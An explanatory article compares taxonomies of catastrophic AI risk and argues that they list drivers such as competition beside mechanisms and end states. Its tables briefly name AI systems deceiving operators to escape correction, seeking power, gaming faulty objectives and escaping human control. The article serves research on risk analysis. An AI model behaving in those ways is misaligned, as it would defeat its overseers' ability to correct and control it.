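# Drivers, mechanisms and end states listed side by side in taxonomies of catastrophic AI risk

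## What drivers, mechanisms and end states are

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help cause, serious harm worldwide. The term covers very different dangers, such as a pathogen that someone designs with an AI system's help, a war that automated weapons escalate before anyone can stop it, and a slow shift of decisions from people to machines. To keep track of these dangers, researchers write taxonomies, which are lists that divide a subject into named categories. Readers use them to check for dangers they may have missed, compare dangers and decide who should work on what.

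Several taxonomies from 2023 and 2024 list competition between AI developers, responsibility spread so widely that nobody holds it, and human dependence on AI side by side, as if each were a separate risk. Competition is a reason for taking dangerous steps, and dependence is a condition that those steps could lead to. A list that puts them on the same level omits this connection. Whether the omission does any harm depends on how people use the list.

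### Catastrophic and existential risk

"Catastrophic" is a much looser term than "existential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the definitions in use, including one by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in which a global catastrophic risk is roughly one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This would include extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

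In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves describes an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe. Even careful writers sometimes confuse the two. Convergence Analysis quotes a model of laboratory pandemics in which each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction, so the phrase makes no sense if read literally, and the modelers must have meant the chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

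A catastrophe need not look like one while it happens. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the suffering comes generations later. He compares some cases to parents who choose not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may already have done permanent damage. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* adds that in some existential catastrophes deaths and economic losses never rise suddenly, so the people living through them may not recognise them. A slow failure is a catastrophe that arrives through many gradual steps, with no single decisive event.

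### Three causal roles

Suppose a delivery firm sets its couriers tight deadlines. To meet them, one courier skips his rest and keeps driving while tired. He falls asleep at the wheel and the van crashes.

When a courier with tight deadlines skips rest and crashes, the deadlines are the driver, a condition or incentive that makes harmful steps more likely without being a harm itself. Many couriers meet tight deadlines without getting hurt. The skipped rest is the mechanism, the process by which a driver (or a fault, such as a worn brake) leads towards harm. The crash is the end state, the harmful condition in which the causal path ends. The ordered chain from drivers through mechanisms to an end state is a pathway, and an entry's causal role is its place on that pathway. A mixed list puts entries with different causal roles at the same level, as in a list of the dangers of delivery work that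 reads "deadlines, skipped rest, crashes".

An AI race, in which competition pushes companies or states to deploy AI unsafely or cede control to it, is a driver. Handing decisions to AI systems that nobody answers for is a mechanism. It is closely related to what some taxonomies call diffusion of responsibility, which is harm from AI built or used by so many parties that no one is primarily accountable. Enfeeblement, the loss of human know-how and self-government as people delegate more and more to machines, is an end state once it becomes irreversible.

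Whether something is a driver, a mechanism or an end state depends on the causal path being examined. A crash is the end state for an accident investigator, but it is one mechanism among several for a creditor asking why the firm went bankrupt. Analysts have some freedom in deciding where a path ends when a risk is merely catastrophic, but much less when it is existential, because an existential outcome is permanent by definition. A condition from which the world can still recover is therefore not yet the end of an existential path.

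### The words of risk analysis

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes existential risk from AI ("x-risk") in terms that engineers had long used for other dangers. Four of these terms matter most here.

| Term | Meaning | In the courier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of danger with the potential to harm | A heavy van at speed with a tired man at the wheel |
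| Exposure | The extent to which people, property or systems face the hazard | Hours on busy roads |
| Vulnerability | Susceptibility to the damage, or anything that increases it | An unfastened seatbelt |
| Failure mode | A particular way in which a system might fail | The courier falls asleep |

Hendrycks and Mazeika join the first three in what they call a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

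"Hazard" here stands for how severe and how widespread the hazard is, and the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. Nobody is supposed to put in numbers and read off a result. The use of the equation is to show where one can intervene, and their own illustration happens to be a car crash: driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces the exposure and wearing a seatbelt reduces the vulnerability. To combine several hazards into one expected risk, an analyst weights each by its probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version that divides the product by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. If humanity lost control of a powerful AI system that ability might be zero, and the risk would then be limitless. (This is a way of saying that permanent losses are a class apart, more than it is arithmetic.)

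Deadlines act on the three factors already in the equation. Because of them, the courier drives faster and more tired, spends longer on the road, and may leave his seatbelt off because he gets out of the van forty times a day. The equation describes the situation shortly before the crash, and deadlines, as a driver of the risk, help to explain how that situation came about. Adding them to the equation as a fourth factor would count their effect twice.

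However, the older vocabulary alone is not enough to assign causal roles. Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe systemic hazards, which arise from the wider social system, for instance from management or an organisation's attitude to safety. By that usage, the deadlines and the speeding van are both hazards, though the deadlines come much earlier in the causal chain. The two researchers list eight dangers from advanced AI under the joint heading "speculative hazards and failure modes", without separating hazards from failure modes.

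Hendrycks and Mazeika object to older methods of accident analysis, which looked for a "root cause" that set off a line of events, because such methods miss feedback loops, multiple causes and remote influences. They would rather ask how various factors contributed to a failure, such as competition that leads teams to cut corners on safety. The delivery firm has a feedback loop of this kind, because after the crash it has one van fewer, the remaining couriers share out the parcels, and their deadlines get tighter. A pathway therefore has to allow for loops and for several drivers at once. Sorting entries by causal role does not commit anyone to a single root cause, although a careless diagram can give that impression.

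### The distinction before 2023

When the 2023 and 2024 taxonomies appeared, at least three sets of terms for separating causes from outcomes were already in use, and each divides them at a slightly different point.

The earliest of them concerns structure. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how technology shapes people's surroundings and incentives, and how existing incentives shape what people do with the technology. By their test, the explanation lies in the structure if changing one person's behaviour would have left the danger much the same. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful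 to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Career and market pressure was the driver, the disabled brake was part of the mechanism, and the death was the end state. Calling the event an accident is accurate but leaves out the part of this sequence a regulator could most easily change.

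*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone wrote with a co-author, advises against making "structural risk" a third category next to accidents and misuse. On their account, structure is mainly a perspective that one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. One can ask instead how much structural causes matter to a given risk. They allow that some risks arise mostly from structural factors and that it can be useful to talk about those as a type. Their advice still applies to mixed lists, because a cause that contributes to many risks is a poor candidate for a separate entry among them.

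Ord supplied a second pair of terms in *The Precipice*. The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines such a factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, while a security factor lowers it. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained that one can divide the total risk into separate dangers, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, or ask how much the total would fall if some condition went away. His example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and guesses that certainty that no such war will happen would remove about a tenth of it, or one in 60. That is far more than the whole risk from asteroids. The figures are his personal judgement, not measurements, but the comparison shows that a factor can matter more than many of the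 risks on a list.

Ord also pointed out that the shares of different factors need not add up to the total, because they overlap. In an invented example, 50 of 100 couriers have tight deadlines. Ten of those 50 crash in a year, as do two of the other 50. If the deadlines cause the difference, abolishing them would prevent eight of the twelve crashes. If they cause it only by making couriers skip rest, enforcing rest would prevent the same eight. Adding the two results would count those eight crashes twice and give a total of sixteen, more than the twelve that happened.

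*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* disputes the distinction between risks and risk factors. If a factor Y raises the probability of a catastrophe X, so that P(X | Y) > P(X), then the catastrophe also raises the probability of the factor, so that P(Y | X) > P(Y). The mathematics is right. Among the invented couriers, a tight deadline raises the probability of a crash from 12% to 20%, and news of a crash raises the probability that the courier had a tight deadline from 50% to 83%. But Ord's question is about what happens when someone removes something, and that relation has a direction. Removing the deadlines would reduce crashes, but reducing crashes with sturdier guard rails would not change the deadlines. The post's second objection, that one thing can be both a risk and a factor, is harder to answer. Climate change might ruin the earth directly, or it might strain international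 relations until something else ruins it. This is a good reason to assign roles to entries on particular paths, rather than give each thing one permanent role.

The third attempt, *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022), covers only AI. Its tree separates sources of existential catastrophe, such as AI systems that seek power against human wishes, from existing risk factors that AI makes worse, including conflict and the decay of people's ability to find out what is true. War appears in both categories. A war severe enough to cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse counts as a source, while a lesser war that damages trust and cooperation counts as a factor, "not the final blow".

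Clarke called the tree a quick attempt. When a reader of *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* suggested that dangerous technologies belonged among the factors, Clarke replied that he had meant cases like a pathogen that kills everyone, but conceded that the boundary was fuzzy. Competition has no branch of its own and falls under "value erosion", which covers both the growing force of competitive pressure and the human powerlessness that results from it, so a driver and an end state share one label even in this tree.

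Terms for separating drivers, mechanisms and end states already existed, but arguably a plain list doesn't need them. A reader who only wants to know what people worry about may lose little when causes and outcomes are listed together. Mixing them may matter more when people use the list. It could affect estimates of likelihood when experts assign a probability to every entry, and priorities when a driver competes for attention with the harm it contributes to. It could also make a slow failure harder to see when its causes, steps and outcome are in different categories.

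## Finding out what a taxonomy sorts by

The first step with any taxonomy is to identify what its categories describe. In a library that shelves books by subject, every label names a subject. If somebody then adds a shelf for large books, a large history of Rome belongs in two places, and visitors have to guess which one to check. The same thing can happen in a list of risks. "Pandemic" describes what might happen, while "competition between developers" describes why it might happen. A pandemic that competition helped to cause would belong under both headings.

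Authors do not always state the question their taxonomy answers, but they usually leave clues. A good one is the noun they choose for their entries, because a list of "sources" is unlikely to be a list of outcomes. Whom they wrote for and what they wanted those readers to do are also clues. Each level of a taxonomy needs its own check, since entries of different kinds can be mixed together under consistent headings.

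According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the way overviews of catastrophic risk choose and group their entries seems "fairly subjective". Four taxonomies from 2022 to 2024 divide much the same dangers very differently, though probably more because their authors had different purposes than because of taste.

### Eight concerns for researchers to work on

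Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their 2022 guide, which includes eight "speculative hazards and failure modes", for empirical AI researchers. They thought that much safety research aimed to reduce existential risk but that nobody had analysed the hazards properly, and they wanted researchers to be able to explain how a given project would help.

| Entry | What Hendrycks and Mazeika mean by it |
|---|---|
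| Weaponization | Someone turns AI to highly destructive ends |
| Enfeeblement | People delegate so much to machines that they lose the know-how to govern themselves |
| Eroded epistemics | Misinformation and manipulative AI systems make humanity less rational |
| Proxy misspecification | A system pursues a faulty, easily measured stand-in for what people value, possibly to an extreme |
| Value lock-in | Technology perpetuates the values of one powerful group, or traps several groups in a poor arrangement |
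| Emergent functionality | A system develops abilities or goals that its designers did not expect |
| Deception | A system misleads people because that helps it to achieve its goals |
| Power-seeking | A system acquires power because power is useful for almost any goal |

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the eight as concerns that empirical research can make less likely, and as ideas that come up all the time in discussions of existential risk from AI. The list is therefore roughly a set of things people worry about that a researcher could help to prevent, and compiling it does not require knowing where each entry lies on a causal path. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that anomaly detection, which means building software that notices when a system behaves unusually, could help to catch a system gaming its objective, a user doing weapons research, an unexpected new ability and possibly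 deception. A researcher in that field can use the list as a checklist, and would gain little from dividing it into causes and outcomes.

In their 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly keep competition, which is a driver, separate from the dangers. They leave it off their list of eight and discuss it elsewhere as a systemic factor, along with safety culture (the attitude of a system's makers towards safety), the cost of safety features and the resources of safety teams. They treat these factors separately because research can make AI safer without fixing any particular failure. For instance, if a safety feature becomes cheaper, later designers are more likely to include it.

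It does not do so everywhere. One passage sorts risks by scope, from a single AI system to the whole of society. Its examples of "operational risks" include competitive pressure and poor safety culture, along with the theft of a model, and an AI arms race is an example of a societal risk. Competition also appears within the entries. In the longer description of enfeeblement, organisations cede control to AI systems to keep up as the world accelerates. People then become economically irrelevant and have few reasons to acquire knowledge or skills. This is a short pathway from a driver to an end state, but the list names only the end state.

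In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's page on AI risk carried a reworded version of the eight, though it now uses four other categories. Hendrycks and Mazeika published their next taxonomy with the Center. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* gives the same list, with "misinformation" in place of eroded epistemics and "proxy gaming" in place of proxy misspecification, and introduces it with a warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and threaten humanity's existence. The new title makes the entries look like eight separate risks of one kind, whereas "hazards and failure modes" at least suggested that they differ in kind.

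### Four sources of risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reorganised the subject for a wide audience. They replaced the eight entries with four categories:

- **Malicious use**: people intentionally use AI to cause widespread harm, for instance with an engineered pathogen.
- **AI race**: companies and states compete at the expense of safety.
- **Organizational risks**: accidents happen because AI systems and the organisations that develop them are complex, and often because safety culture is weak.
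- **Rogue AIs**: people fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

They call these four "risk sources that warrant intervention" and describe the causes behind them as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal to the AI system. For this division they cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or independently. The categories sort risks by where the danger comes from, which suits the paper's purpose because each source calls for different remedies. Restricted access and legal liability could limit malicious use, regulation and international coordination could slow a race, and outside audits could make organisations safer. Rogue AIs would need more technical research.

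Competition was one systemic factor among many in the 2022 guide and is now one of the four main categories. Hendrycks and colleagues promoted it because they think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that people failed to cooperate and end competitive races. They do not estimate a probability, but they explain how competition could lead to catastrophe. A military leader might think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, while going without them means a 99% chance of losing a war. If he regards defeat as the end of everything, he may accept the 10% risk, and his opponent may reason the same way. Each decision looks rational to the person who makes it, but together they put everyone in more danger.

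Hendrycks and colleagues use historical cases to argue that competition can lead companies to neglect safety. Ford planned the Pinto in the 1960s under pressure from foreign manufacturers, allowed only 25 months for design and production, and sold it with a petrol tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases support the argument, but they can't establish how much an AI race adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that they do.

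Enfeeblement moved in the opposite direction. It was one of eight entries in 2022, but in the 2023 overview it is a paragraph in the chapter on the AI race. The paragraph is in the part on corporate competition, in a subsection on the automated economy, after mass unemployment and automated research. It describes people gradually becoming dependent, without any violent takeover by AI. A fictional story later in the chapter covers the same ground.

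That paragraph mostly attributes enfeeblement to people giving up functions "out of convenience" and to society becoming too complex and fast for them to manage without help. Its position, however, suggests that competition drives enfeeblement, so a reader who knows only the table of contents would miss the other driver. Competition may well speed this up, as it does in the fictional story, but convenience would remain a driver even if every company agreed to slow down.

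Most of the other entries from 2022 are easier to trace. Deception, power-seeking and the gaming of faulty objectives are now under rogue AIs. Weaponization is split between malicious use (bioterrorism) and the AI race (automated warfare). The closest matches to eroded epistemics and value lock-in are persuasive AI and the irreversible concentration of power, both under malicious use.

Towards the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they have treated the four sources separately although they interact, and spend about a page on examples. In one, a corporate race might lead a company to save money on information security, and one of its AI systems might then leak to someone with malicious intent. The race makes an organisational failure more likely, which in turn makes malicious use more likely.

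In their next example, an intense race and poor organisational safety lead a research team to mistake general advances in capability for progress on safety. More capable models then arrive sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and further intensifies the race. Eventually somebody releases a very powerful system and loses control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues add a military case, in which an arms race produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, making a loss of control deadlier.

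On the same pages, Hendrycks and colleagues connect AI to existing problems. They say AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely, and manipulation could undermine democracy and so help bring about a permanent totalitarian regime. Very rapid automation could lead to enfeeblement, which they here call an existential risk. They conclude that people who want to reduce existential risk should support broad measures as well as targeted ones such as technical research on control.

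All three of the connected examples start with a race. A few imagined cases can't show how often events would take this course, but they show where Hendrycks and colleagues think competition belongs on a causal path. That position is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, which calls the four categories "proximate causes". A proximate cause is normally the one closest to the harm. When a leaked system ends up with a terrorist, the terrorist's attack is the proximate cause and the race is a remote one. The Center for AI Safety was more careful when it announced the paper in *AI Safety Newsletter 11*, mentioning "the precise risks posed by AI" separately from "the structural dynamics". But Hendrycks still uses the same four categories in *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a chapter of his later textbook.

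### Six types of accountability

Critch and Russell (2023) published a very different taxonomy the same month in *TASRA* ("Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"). They wanted it to cover every society-scale harm that AI technology could cause. Most research on such risks had concentrated on a single advanced system with the wrong goals, and they thought this left out harms from the interaction of many systems and from the misuse of systems that worked as intended.

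Critch and Russell's method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every way a system could fail. The analyst starts with the event to avoid and splits it into cases according to whether some condition holds, then splits those cases again. If the cases at each step cover every possibility, the final cases do too. Critch and Russell start with societal-scale harm from AI technology and ask up to five questions about the people who created the technology, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of risk.

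| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and set off the "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, written to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
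| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | A popular email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | Someone converts delivery drones to carry explosives |

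If the answer to all five questions is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth type, state weaponization, which includes the use of AI in war and law enforcement. All the examples in the table are hypothetical except the trading programs, which wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, although people later reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive taxonomy is not necessarily useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but teach us nothing. A taxonomy is only useful, they argue, if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new dangers and which policies might work. For example, a law that punishes intentional harm does little about a company that honestly misjudged its own product.

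The tree sorts only by facts about the creators, as the courier example shows. Suppose a company sells dispatch software that tightens deadlines all over a country, and many more couriers skip rest and crash. If the company expected to sell only a few copies in one town, the harm is "bigger than expected". If it expected wide use but no crashes, the harm is "worse than expected". If it foresaw the crashes and sold the software anyway, the type is "willful indifference". If the deadlines tightened because programs from a dozen companies kept undercutting one another, the type is diffusion of responsibility. The deadlines, the skipped rest and the crashes could be the same in all four cases.

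Critch and Russell describe their Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, as a hedge. The other five types depend on what a technology's creators expected or intended, which presupposes a group of creators who can be said to expect or intend something. When systems with different makers and purposes interact, there may be no such group. Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention, and without Type 1 their own taxonomy would have the same gap. Their first question separates out every case in which the assumption fails, so the remaining questions can safely rely on it.

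The tree guarantees a place for every harm, but two people may still disagree about which place is right. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists publish an algorithm that predicts facts about people, including how likely they are to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, and the police use it to choose suspects. Some rejected applicants turn to theft, more arrests follow, and the predictions get worse for everyone who resembles them. Critch and Russell file this under diffusion of responsibility, although one team created the algorithm. The tree's opening question is about who created a technology, while their description of the type also covers its use. They later remark that the same story illustrates an impact far beyond what the first creators probably intended, which seems to fit another of their types, "bigger than expected".

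Critch and Russell discuss competition and human dependence on AI under diffuse responsibility, not as separate types. Competitive pressure drives their story of the "Production Web", in which automated companies slowly escape human control. They compare a dependent humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else. Willful indifference is a type of its own, but they say that indifferent creators also make the harms of the earlier types more likely.

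### Two taxonomies in one repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, built *The AI Risk Repository*, a public database of 777 risks from 43 existing taxonomies and similar frameworks. A later edition has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team hoped to give auditors, policymakers, companies and researchers a common frame of reference, because existing classifications often used the same words for different things.

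The AI Risk Repository compiles risks from existing frameworks that classify AI risks. In April 2024 its researchers searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint servers for these frameworks, then followed citations in both directions and asked experts what they had missed. They tried to copy the risks from each document as presented, without reinterpreting them. They sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which means choosing the most suitable existing taxonomy, classifying the risks with it, changing it wherever risks do not fit, and repeating until it is stable.

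Slattery and colleagues wanted a single classification, but they had no good way to translate between the two kinds they found in their sources. Some sources classified broad causes, meaning how, when or why a risk arises. Others classified particular hazards and harms without exploring their causes. For example, "diffusion of responsibility", which is Critch and Russell's Type 1, does not correspond to any narrower category such as "misuse" or "noisy training data". An accident and a deliberate attack can both involve misuse of some kind, and noisy data may be one company's fault or nobody's in particular.

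"The AI Risk Repository" presents two taxonomies to be used together. The causal one began with Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also used as the starting point for their four kinds of cause, and went through three rounds of revision. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each category has an "other" option for unclear cases. Someone interested in discrimination can filter the database for cases that arise before deployment, such as when a developer trains a system on toxic content.

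For the other taxonomy, which sorts risks into domains, they began with a 2022 classification by Weidinger and colleagues of the risks from language models. It had six areas, among them misinformation, malicious uses, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Many risks in the database had no place in it, most often those to do with failures of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or other failures to govern AI development. Slattery and colleagues added categories for them and arrived at seven domains with 23 subdomains. (The later edition has 24, the new one being risks from the interaction of several AI systems.)

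Four of the subdomains matter most for drivers and end states. The percentages are from the 2024 edition.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 1% | 12% |
| Governance failure | Regulation and oversight fail to keep pace with AI | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4% | 32% |
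| Power centralization | AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4% | 37% |
| Loss of human agency | People delegate key decisions to AI, lose control and may become "cognitively enfeebled" | Human-computer interaction | 4% | 27% |

These figures measure how often the collected documents list something as a risk, not how likely or serious it is, which the repository does not record. The 1% for competition may also be low partly because of how Slattery and colleagues counted. They assigned a risk that touched several domains only to the most relevant one, and took each risk as its source presented it. If an author described a race only as the reason for some other danger, the race would probably not have its own entry.

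Slattery and colleagues found a real division between causes and hazards in their sources, but they had to list competition, an important driver, with the harms. Their causal taxonomy covers only who or what caused a risk, whether on purpose, and when. It has no category for why someone took the dangerous step, so an AI race and a terrorist attack can both count as human-caused.

### Where the lists are mixed

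Two entries with different causal roles are enough to show that a level of a taxonomy is mixed. Competition and human dependence on AI are a good pair to look for because they lie near opposite ends of a pathway. The table shows where each taxonomy puts them and which levels are mixed.

| Taxonomy | Competition | Human dependence on AI | Mixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | A systemic factor outside the eight | One of the eight | Yes, within the eight |
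| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | One of four main categories | A paragraph in the category on races | Yes, among the four and more so beneath them |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Not a type | Not a type | No |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Not a category | Not a category | No |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain taxonomy | A subdomain | Part of a subdomain | Yes, among domains and subdomains |

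The 2022 list of eight concerns mixes mechanisms with end states even without competition on it, because deception is a way people might lose control and enfeeblement is a state in which they have lost it.

The four categories from 2023 are a less obvious case. They are sorted by one thing, since all four are sources of danger and none is an end state. But they still mix causal roles, because a race is a driver while malicious use is itself a dangerous step. The roles are much more mixed within the categories, where the chapter on races includes cyberattacks, mass unemployment, evolutionary pressure on AI systems and, eventually, enfeeblement.

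All six types in Critch and Russell's taxonomy describe the creators and what they knew or wanted, but this is clear only when the types are read with their questions. From the names alone, the taxonomy can look mixed, because "diffusion of responsibility" sounds like a mechanism and "state weaponization" sounds like something a state does with a finished system. The names can therefore mislead readers when somebody copies them into another list without the questions.

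In the domain taxonomy, competitive dynamics and increased inequality are both subdomains of "socioeconomic and environmental harms", though competitive dynamics are a reason for taking risks and increased inequality is a harm. The seven domains are also mixed, because "malicious actors and misuse" is a cause and "socioeconomic and environmental harms" are outcomes. The mixture matters little when an auditor uses the subdomains to check that nothing is missing, as Slattery and colleagues recommend. They also suggest that researchers use the repository to decide what to work on. The repository does not record how one risk leads to another, and this matters more for that purpose.

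## Sorting the entries by causal role

Lists of risks rarely include each entry's causal role, so readers who want to know how the entries relate have to work out the roles themselves. Three tests can identify most of these roles. Each test uses an entry's definition rather than its name, because two lists can give the same name to different things.

1. The harm test: suppose the entry happened in full and nothing followed from it. Would anyone suffer harm? If not, the entry is a driver or a mechanism.
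2. The definition test: do the authors, in defining the entry, mention another risk that it raises? If so, it comes before that risk on at least one path.
3. The branching test: can the entry lie on paths to several different end states? If so, it is probably a cause that they share, and listing it beside them puts a cause next to its own effects.

The harm test counts only the harm an entry would do even if "nothing followed" from it. Two companies can race each other for years without hurting anybody if every system they release happens to work, so the race itself does not pass. The harm must also be as serious as those the list covers. A courier who skips his rest may get a headache, but a headache is too minor to count in a list of fatal dangers.

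The definition test is the quickest because it only requires reading. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, the current online edition of Slattery and colleagues' database, the definition of competitive dynamics includes the words "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which places competition before the release of unsafe systems. A definition that mentions no other risk is weaker evidence, because authors leave things out. Hendrycks and colleagues define malicious use without mentioning any other risk, but then explain that severe malicious use could destabilise society and make other risks more likely.

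Dangerous capabilities are a good example for the branching test. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists three ways they could lead to mass harm: a malicious person uses them, an AI system with the wrong goals uses them, or the system fails.

None of the tests separates drivers from mechanisms. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an entry is something that happens (a mechanism) or a standing reason for things to happen (a driver). We can ask what day a system deceived its operators, but it makes little sense to ask what day competition took place. This check is rough and works badly for gradual processes.

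### Sixteen entries

The classifications below hold for the paths the authors describe. They are judgements, and having two people code a list separately is useful because the entries they disagree about usually have unclear definitions. The eight hazards from 2022 are fairly easy to code.

| Entry | Harmful alone? | Raises another risk by definition? | Several end states? | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
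| Weaponization | No | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | A weapon hurts nobody until someone uses it or it misfires |
| Enfeeblement | Yes | No | No | End state | People can no longer govern themselves |
| Eroded epistemics | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | Most of the damage comes from the decisions that misled people then make |
| Proxy misspecification | No | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | A faulty objective matters only when a system pursues it |
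| Value lock-in | Yes | No | Yes | End state | People live under poor values that they cannot change |
| Emergent functionality | No | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | An unforeseen ability makes loss of control more likely |
| Deception | No | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | A system that misleads its operators can escape correction |
| Power-seeking | No | Yes | Yes | Mechanism | A system that gathers power becomes harder to control |

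None of the eight is a driver, which fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's decision to discuss competition elsewhere. Six are mechanisms, and some lead to others on the list. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a system that seeks power has a reason to pretend it shares human values, so power-seeking can cause deception. They also call weaponization a possible "on-ramp" to other existential risks.

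Two of these classifications are open to question. Eroded epistemics is a mechanism while misinformation is spreading, but once the public has lost the ability to reason together, it is a lasting condition that contributes to later harms as a driver. Proxy misspecification includes both a poorly chosen objective and the process that makes it dangerous, in which a system pursues that objective to an extreme.

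The other eight entries are the four categories of the 2023 overview, Critch and Russell's Type 1 and three subdomains from the MIT database.

| Entry | Harmful alone? | Raises another risk by definition? | Several end states? | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Yes | No | Yes | Mechanism and end state | The definition covers both the attack and the devastation |
| AI race | No | Yes | Yes | Driver | It pushes people to deploy unsafe systems or cede control |
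| Organizational risks | Partly | Yes | Yes | Driver and mechanism | Weak safety culture encourages accidents, and the entry includes both |
| Rogue AIs | Unclear | No | Yes | Mechanism or end state | The name fits both a kind of system and a loss of control |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Yes | No | Yes | A whole pathway | The definition includes the harm as well as the missing accountability |
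| Competitive dynamics | No | Yes | Yes | Driver | It gives developers a reason to take risks |
| Governance failure | No | Yes | Yes | Driver | Poor oversight leaves other dangers unchecked |
| Loss of human agency | Partly | Yes | No | Mechanism and end state | The definition runs from delegation to enfeeblement |

Only three of these eight entries have a single role, and all three are drivers. The other five cover at least two stages of a path. Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", is an extreme case. Critch and Russell's tree starts from harm to society, so all of their types pass the harm test automatically. Without the tree, the name describes a different entry, which fails the test because a system that nobody is responsible for may still work well.

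The MIT AI Risk Initiative's entry for loss of human agency contains almost a complete causal pathway in one sentence. The neighbouring subdomain, overreliance, covers users who trust AI systems too much, and its definition includes the risk that this compromises their autonomy. The two subdomains have equal rank in the database, but overreliance is a step towards loss of agency.

### The hard cases

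"Rogue AIs" is ambiguous even within the 2023 overview. As a category, it means a failure of control. In the chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss people who might release rogue AIs on purpose, and there it means a kind of system. A system that pursues goals its operators reject is at most a mechanism if they soon switch it off. If nobody can ever switch it off and it goes on to run the world, humanity has reached an end state. The easiest solution is to have two entries, one for systems that act against their operators' wishes and one for permanent loss of control. The MIT database has an entry for the first, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

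Value lock-in is hard to classify for a different reason. Somebody who grows up under a locked-in regime may never miss what it prevented. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe two versions, a regime that enforces narrow values and a poor arrangement that nobody can leave. Both are bad enough to pass the harm test, provided that "harm" includes the loss of a better future that people would otherwise have had, so value lock-in is an end state.

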